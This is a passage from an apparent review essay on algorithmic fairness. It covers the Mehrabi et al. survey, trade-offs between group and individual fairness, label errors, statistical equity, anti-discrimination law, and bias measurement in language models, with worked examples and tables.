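Group and individual fairness can also conflict. Suppose a bank's model produces scores that differ between two groups, and the bank adjusts its decisions until it approves the same share of each. It has to apply a different rule to each group, so two applicants with the same details and the same original score can get different decisions. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. They define individual fairness as a requirement that the difference between two people's predictions be at most a fixed multiple of the difference between their relevant details. Two people with identical details must then get identical predictions, which the bank's adjusted rules cannot guarantee.

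Most of the methods Benítez-Peña and colleagues review try to balance group and individual fairness during training. A typical method adds a penalty for gaps between groups and another for gaps between similar people, and the developer sets the weight of each. They find little guidance on how to choose these weights. They also find that researchers test most methods on the same few datasets, including COMPAS, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to images or text.

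Some researchers cited in the survey doubt that the conflict is inevitable and suggest that it sometimes comes from biased data. If past loan officers understated women's incomes, for instance, a woman and a man with the same recorded income are not really similar. Treating them differently might then be fair to both, but the bank can defend doing so only if it has evidence that the records are wrong.

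### Which definition suits which bias?

Mehrabi and colleagues do not match the survey's types of bias to particular definitions of fairness. They do advise readers to consider the sources of bias when dealing with fairness, and they note that measurement errors can affect how well a definition works.

In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) model a firm that accepts everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The firm uses faulty data to choose cutoffs that satisfy a fairness rule, such as equal true positive rates, which requires accepting the same share of qualified people from each group. They ask whether those cutoffs still satisfy the rule when checked against correct data.

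| Error in the data | Rules that still hold | Rules that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified | Demographic parity, equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
| Unqualified people in the advantaged group recorded as qualified | Demographic parity, equal false positive rates | Equal true positive rates |
| Disadvantaged group's features understated | Generally none | Generally all three |

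Suppose a lender wrongly records 20 out of 100 qualified women as unqualified, at random. The other 80 are still a fair sample of qualified women, so the measured true positive rate is correct. But the 20 now count as unqualified, and many of them have high scores, so the false positive rate looks higher than it is. Neither kind of labeling error affects demographic parity, because it ignores the labels. Errors in features are harder to avoid because they change the scores themselves, but equal false positive rates still hold if the errors affect only qualified people.

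Liao and Naghizadeh also introduced errors into real credit-score data by understating how often Black borrowers repaid. With no fairness rule, even a fairly low error rate led the profit-maximizing lender to reject every Black applicant. Every fairness rule they tried prevented this, but the cutoffs for getting a loan rose for both groups. A lender can therefore satisfy a fairness rule while denying loans to qualified people of both races.

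The same reasoning casts doubt on both sides' figures for COMPAS, where the recorded outcome is arrest. If police missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones, and missed them at random, some white defendants whom COMPAS correctly flagged would look like false positives. The true false positive rate for white defendants would be below 23%, and the true gap would be larger than the one ProPublica found. The share of flags on white defendants that were correct would be higher than the recorded 59%, and part of the recorded difference in base rates would come from policing.

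Later work has not fully closed the gap between the two taxonomies. Barr and colleagues build on the survey's feedback loop, and their flowchart includes a check for biased data. If the data are biased, they recommend group measures over individual ones, because most group measures compare predictions with real outcomes. But that comparison is unreliable when the recorded outcomes are themselves wrong. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, and it is the only rule in Liao and Naghizadeh's analysis that is robust to both labeling errors. A developer needs to know whose records are wrong and in which direction, but the flowchart has no step for checking this.

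## Is the survey's scope too narrow?

Most of the survey's definitions of fairness use only a model's predictions, the recorded outcomes and people's attributes. Several critics think this leaves out too much. To find out whose records are wrong, a developer also has to know how police patrol or how loan officers treat applicants.

### The case for a narrow scope

Mehrabi and colleagues wrote for researchers who build models and need definitions they can compute. An engineer can calculate the gap between a model's error rates for women and men and train the model to shrink it, but an instruction to treat people justly gives her nothing to calculate. Computable definitions also let outsiders test a company's product, as ProPublica did with COMPAS.

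The survey doesn't claim to cover discrimination in full. It refers readers elsewhere for legal and economic theory, and it warns that a model can meet a fairness definition today and still harm the disadvantaged group over time. For example, a lender that relaxes its cutoff for one group may approve people who then default and end up with worse credit records.

Mehrabi and colleagues also acknowledge that most fairness constraints come from the West, and later evidence supports this. Lenders and Oloo (2024), in *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 1,570 papers from computer science and law. Most first authors worked in North America or Europe, and most papers that named a country or region named one there.

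Lenders and Oloo describe an algorithm that predicted students' grades, partly from practice exams, when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. Schools in Bangladesh that teach A-levels don't usually hold practice exams, so their students had to take hurriedly arranged ones. Many of these schools also lacked digital records of past results, so the algorithm used international averages, which were lower than their students' actual results. An audit that compared only races and sexes within Britain would have missed this problem.

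### From equality to equity

The survey's authors also say that researchers have neglected equity, and two of the five tried to fill the gap. Mehrabi, Huang and Morstatter (2020), in *Statistical Equity*, proposed a definition that compensates for past decisions. It adds each group's past rate of an outcome to its rate in the model's predictions, and requires the sums to be equal:

P(Y=y | A=a) + P(Ŷ=y | A=a) = P(Y=y | A=b) + P(Ŷ=y | A=b)

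Suppose a bank used to approve 50% of men and 30% of women. Demographic parity would require equal approval rates from now on. Statistical equity would require women's rate to be 20 percentage points higher than men's, such as 50% for women and 30% for men. Both sexes would then have the same approval rate over the whole period, because the formula assumes equal numbers of women and men, and as many new decisions as old ones.

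To train a model this way, the three researchers minimize βF + (1−β)L. F is the squared gap between the two sums, L is the prediction error, and β sets how much fairness counts. They tested the method on the COMPAS data and on Adult, a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex was the protected attribute in both. These are their results with β at 0.5:

| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap reduced by | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap reduced by |
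|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 84.8% | – | 66.8% | – |
| Demographic parity | 84.4% | 1.3 points | 66.4% | 2.3 points |
| Statistical equity | 82.0% | 2.6 points | 65.2% | 4.8 points |

This gap is the difference between women and men when past outcomes and predictions are combined. Statistical equity has a built-in advantage on this measure because it trains the model to reduce almost exactly this gap. The researchers also simulated a feedback loop by repeatedly adding the model's predictions to its training data and retraining it. Statistical equity again reduced the gap more than demographic parity did.

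The formula treats past differences between groups the same way whether or not they were unfair. If the men in the COMPAS data reoffended more often than the women, the formula pushes the model to predict more reoffending among women, who would then be penalized for the men's crimes.

The researchers also asked 150 online workers to choose between equity and equal shares. When they saw the two ideas as pictures, 134 preferred equity. For school loans, 115 wanted to consider who had received scholarships before. But 91 preferred equal shares of government housing for each race, and 106 preferred equal college admissions for students whose parents had and had not gone to college. So we can't tell from people's general support for equity where they would want an algorithm to apply it.

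### Data, models and institutions

Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues (2022) write in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* that surveys of algorithmic bias tend to cover only one source of bias or one class of solution. They include the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues among these, but credit it with covering both data and processes. Their review of more than 245 articles also draws on research into search engines, recommender systems and human-computer interaction. They trace bias to six parts of a system: its input, output, model, training data, users and third parties. On freelance marketplaces, for instance, women and people of color ranked lower partly because other people had given them lower ratings.

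This criticism is only partly fair, because the survey's loop includes users and its entry on social bias deals with ratings. The bigger omission is explainability. The survey mentions interpretability only in passing, while Orphanou and colleagues treat explainability as a main part of dealing with bias. A borrower who learns from an explanation that the bank recorded the wrong income can challenge the refusal, even if the model's error rates are the same for every group.

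NIST called for a wider scope in its March 2022 guidance on AI bias, asking developers to consider human and systemic bias as well as data and algorithms. Systemic bias comes from institutions operating in ways that disadvantage some groups. Human bias includes filling gaps in the evidence with assumptions, as when police suspect someone because of the neighborhood they live in. Reva Schwartz, who led the work, said that organizations "often default to overly technical solutions".

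The survey has an entry on systemic discrimination, which cites a study of employers who preferred competent candidates with backgrounds and hobbies like their own. But its three kinds of remedy change the data, the training or the model's outputs. None of these will help if managers ignore a model whenever it recommends someone unlike themselves.

The best reply is that an institution also needs measurements to know whether it has a problem, and NIST accepts that computational sources of bias "remain highly important". Lenders and Oloo describe a project that combined both approaches. Computer scientists, economists and legal scholars worked with staff of the US Office of Tax Analysis to check whether tax audits affected Black taxpayers more. The tax data did not include race, so the team estimated it. They found a racial disparity and looked for ways to reduce it within the office's limits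 on money and time. The team measured the disparity with a group statistic of the kind the survey covers, but they needed the tax officials' knowledge to find a workable remedy.

### Is "explainable" discrimination legal?

Mehrabi et al. attribute discrimination, but not bias, to human prejudice. They call discrimination "explainable" when another attribute justifies the difference between groups, and describe this as "acceptable and legal". Their example is the gap in pay and working hours that Kamiran and Žliobaitė studied.

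Suppose the men at a company work 42 hours a week at $25 an hour and the women work 36 hours at $23. The men earn $1,050 and the women $828, a gap of $222. At the average wage of $24, the men's six extra hours make up $144 of the gap. The other $78 comes from the difference in hourly pay. On the survey's account, the $144 would be legal, and the $78 would be illegal unless something else explained it.

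Explaining a gap statistically doesn't make it legal. The men may work longer because their manager offers overtime mostly to men, in which case discrimination produced the "explained" part of the gap too. Even when a variable accounts for a gap, a court also asks whether the employer had a good enough reason to use that variable.

In the United States, the answer can depend on which law a worker uses. The Equal Pay Act covers only sex and compares people in substantially similar jobs (Wang, 2025, *Identities are not Interchangeable*). Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, also covers race and doesn't require the jobs to be similar. It can prohibit a neutral rule that disadvantages one group, unless the employer shows that the rule is job-related and necessary for the business.

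Under a similar test in EU law, the rule must serve a legitimate aim, and the means must be appropriate and necessary. The European Court of Justice applied this reasoning in the 1986 *Bilka* case, in which a German department store had restricted part-time workers' access to its pension scheme. The court held that if the restriction affected far more women than men, it was unlawful unless the store could justify it on grounds unrelated to sex, and that the women's shorter hours were not enough to justify it.

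The survey also classifies indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group, as "unexplainable" and therefore illegal. But US and EU law allow employers to justify indirect discrimination, and on far more grounds than direct discrimination.

### Does one formula suit every attribute?

In the survey's formulas, A can stand for race, sex or any other protected attribute. Wang cites the survey as an example of how researchers habitually treat these attributes as interchangeable. Wang argues that anyone who applies a measure designed for one kind of discrimination to another should justify doing so.

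Wang gives the example of a well-known benchmark that tests language models on 16 stereotypes, including that women don't belong in science and that Asians drive badly. Its designers combined every stereotype with every group, so it treats "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the usual stereotype is closer to the opposite. Insults also depend on the group. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a subtle insult, but the word is unlikely to offend members of many other groups.

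The law also distinguishes between attributes. A US government agency that uses race in an algorithm must show a compelling interest and tailor the use narrowly to it. To use sex, the agency needs only an important interest and a substantial connection between that interest and the use. The same algorithm could therefore be legal if it used sex but illegal if it used race. The main US law on age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over, but a popular test of language models compares people over 60 with everyone younger. That test also includes decisions about dating, where most people think it reasonable to consider age and sex.

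Disability shows the problem most clearly, but Lenders and Oloo found only eight papers on disability in 15 years of research. A blind applicant may need more time for an online test, someone who has been ill may have a gap in their résumé, and software that analyzes video interviews may fail for a person with a speech impairment. An employer that calculates one acceptance rate for all disabled applicants could miss a serious problem affecting any one of these groups.

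Dividing people into smaller groups makes the figures less reliable. Suppose a model accepts 75% of qualified applicants. Chance alone could easily move the measured rate by 19 percentage points in either direction in a sample of 20, but by only about 2 points in a sample of 2,000. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors should use statistical tests that account for group size, because fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. New York City's cruder rules for auditing hiring tools let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

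Wang concedes that shared measures often work. A measure of the pay gap between women and men can also be used for disabled workers, and adding a neglected group to an existing test is much easier than designing a new one. The survey's list of protected attributes partly reflects the differences between groups, since US credit law covers age and marital status while housing law covers disability and family status. A general formula is a reasonable starting point as long as its user checks that the comparison makes sense for the group.

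### From word embeddings to chatbots

The survey's section on language describes research from around 2019, and most of it is now history. Besides word embeddings, it covers a measure of gender bias in text written by early language models:

bias(w) = log(P(w | f) / P(w | m))

Here w is any word, f is a set of female words such as "she" and "woman", and m is a set of male ones. If "nurse" were four times as likely to appear with female words as with male ones, its score would be log 4, or about 1.39. A word with no gender bias scores 0.

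The survey also describes a translation program that used the feminine Spanish word for "friend" when the friend was a nurse and the masculine one when the friend was a doctor. It reports a 2019 finding by May and colleagues that BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, showed less bias than older systems on a test of word associations. May and colleagues did not claim that BERT was unbiased. We can infer little from this result about current chatbots, which write long answers and follow instructions.

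Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, describe the survey as a useful broad framework that isn't specific to language. They add harms that don't involve refusing someone a loan or a job. For example, when a man mentions that he is an autistic dad and a chatbot answers "I'm sorry to hear that", the reply treats autism as a misfortune.

Gallegos and colleagues also propose fairness goals for generated text, some of which conflict. One goal is for neutral words to be equally likely whichever group the text is about, which means a bias score of 0 for "nurse". Another is for the model to reproduce the word frequencies in a reference dataset. If that dataset reflects the real workforce, in which most nurses are women, a model can't meet both goals. The survey likewise left open whether image searches for chief executives should reflect the real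 workforce.

A third goal, invariance, requires the same answer when one group replaces another in the question. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that the answer should sometimes differ. A US military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model should give men and women different answers when they ask whether they could be drafted. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may also do more harm than calling a girl a terrorist. Wang and colleagues tested ten models on 16,000 questions about such differences and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire.

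In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that no general-purpose language model can be fair by the standard definitions. Fairness through unawareness fails because ordinary text is full of clues about people. In their example, a sentence says that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal, and removing Portugal would remove the reason her trip was easy.

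Group definitions also fail because whether a model meets them can depend on who uses it. Suppose a model invites 60% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones to interview, for women and men alike. At one company, half of the applicants of each sex are qualified, so the model invites 40% of both and satisfies demographic parity. At another, where half of the men but only a quarter of the women are qualified, the same model invites 40% of the men and 30% of the women.

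Combining fair models can also produce an unfair system. Suppose two models each approve half of the women and half of the men, and an applicant needs approval from both. If the models approve the same men and their decisions about women are unrelated, half of the men get through but only a quarter of the women do.

These examples don't depend on how capable the models are, so the argument still applies to models released since 2024. It rules out guaranteeing that a model is fair in every use, but testing a model for one use can still be useful, and Anthis and colleagues recommend testing in specific contexts. They acknowledge that they haven't proved their claims mathematically or measured how close a model could come to fairness in practice.

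### When a language model screens applicants

Gallegos and colleagues note that definitions such as equalized odds and demographic parity apply without changes when a language model sorts text into classes. An employer that asks a model for a yes or no on each job application can therefore use most of the survey's definitions, if it has the information they require.

| Definition | Does it apply? |
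|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Yes. The employer needs only the decisions and each applicant's group. |
| Conditional statistical parity | Yes, if the employer can name a legitimate factor, such as a required license. |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds, treatment equality | Yes, if the employer knows which applicants were qualified, including those it rejected. |
| Test fairness | Only if the model also gives scores and the employer learns the outcomes. |
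| Fairness through awareness | Yes, if the employer can define which applicants are similar for this job. |
| Fairness through unawareness | Hard to guarantee, because a résumé can reveal sex or race without stating it. |
| Counterfactual fairness | In principle, but it requires a causal account of how group membership affects a résumé. |
| Fairness in relational domains | Only with data on applicants' social ties, which few applications contain. |

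A common shortcut for testing counterfactual fairness is to change the name on a résumé and see whether the model's answer changes. A change is good evidence of a problem, but a model that passes may still be unfair, because an applicant of another sex or race might also have had different schools, jobs and career breaks. Anthis and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that change only the wording of a text.

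The employer also needs to test the whole system in the form it will use. Lenders and Oloo cite a study in which hiring software's results could change depending on whether it received a résumé as plain text or as a PDF.
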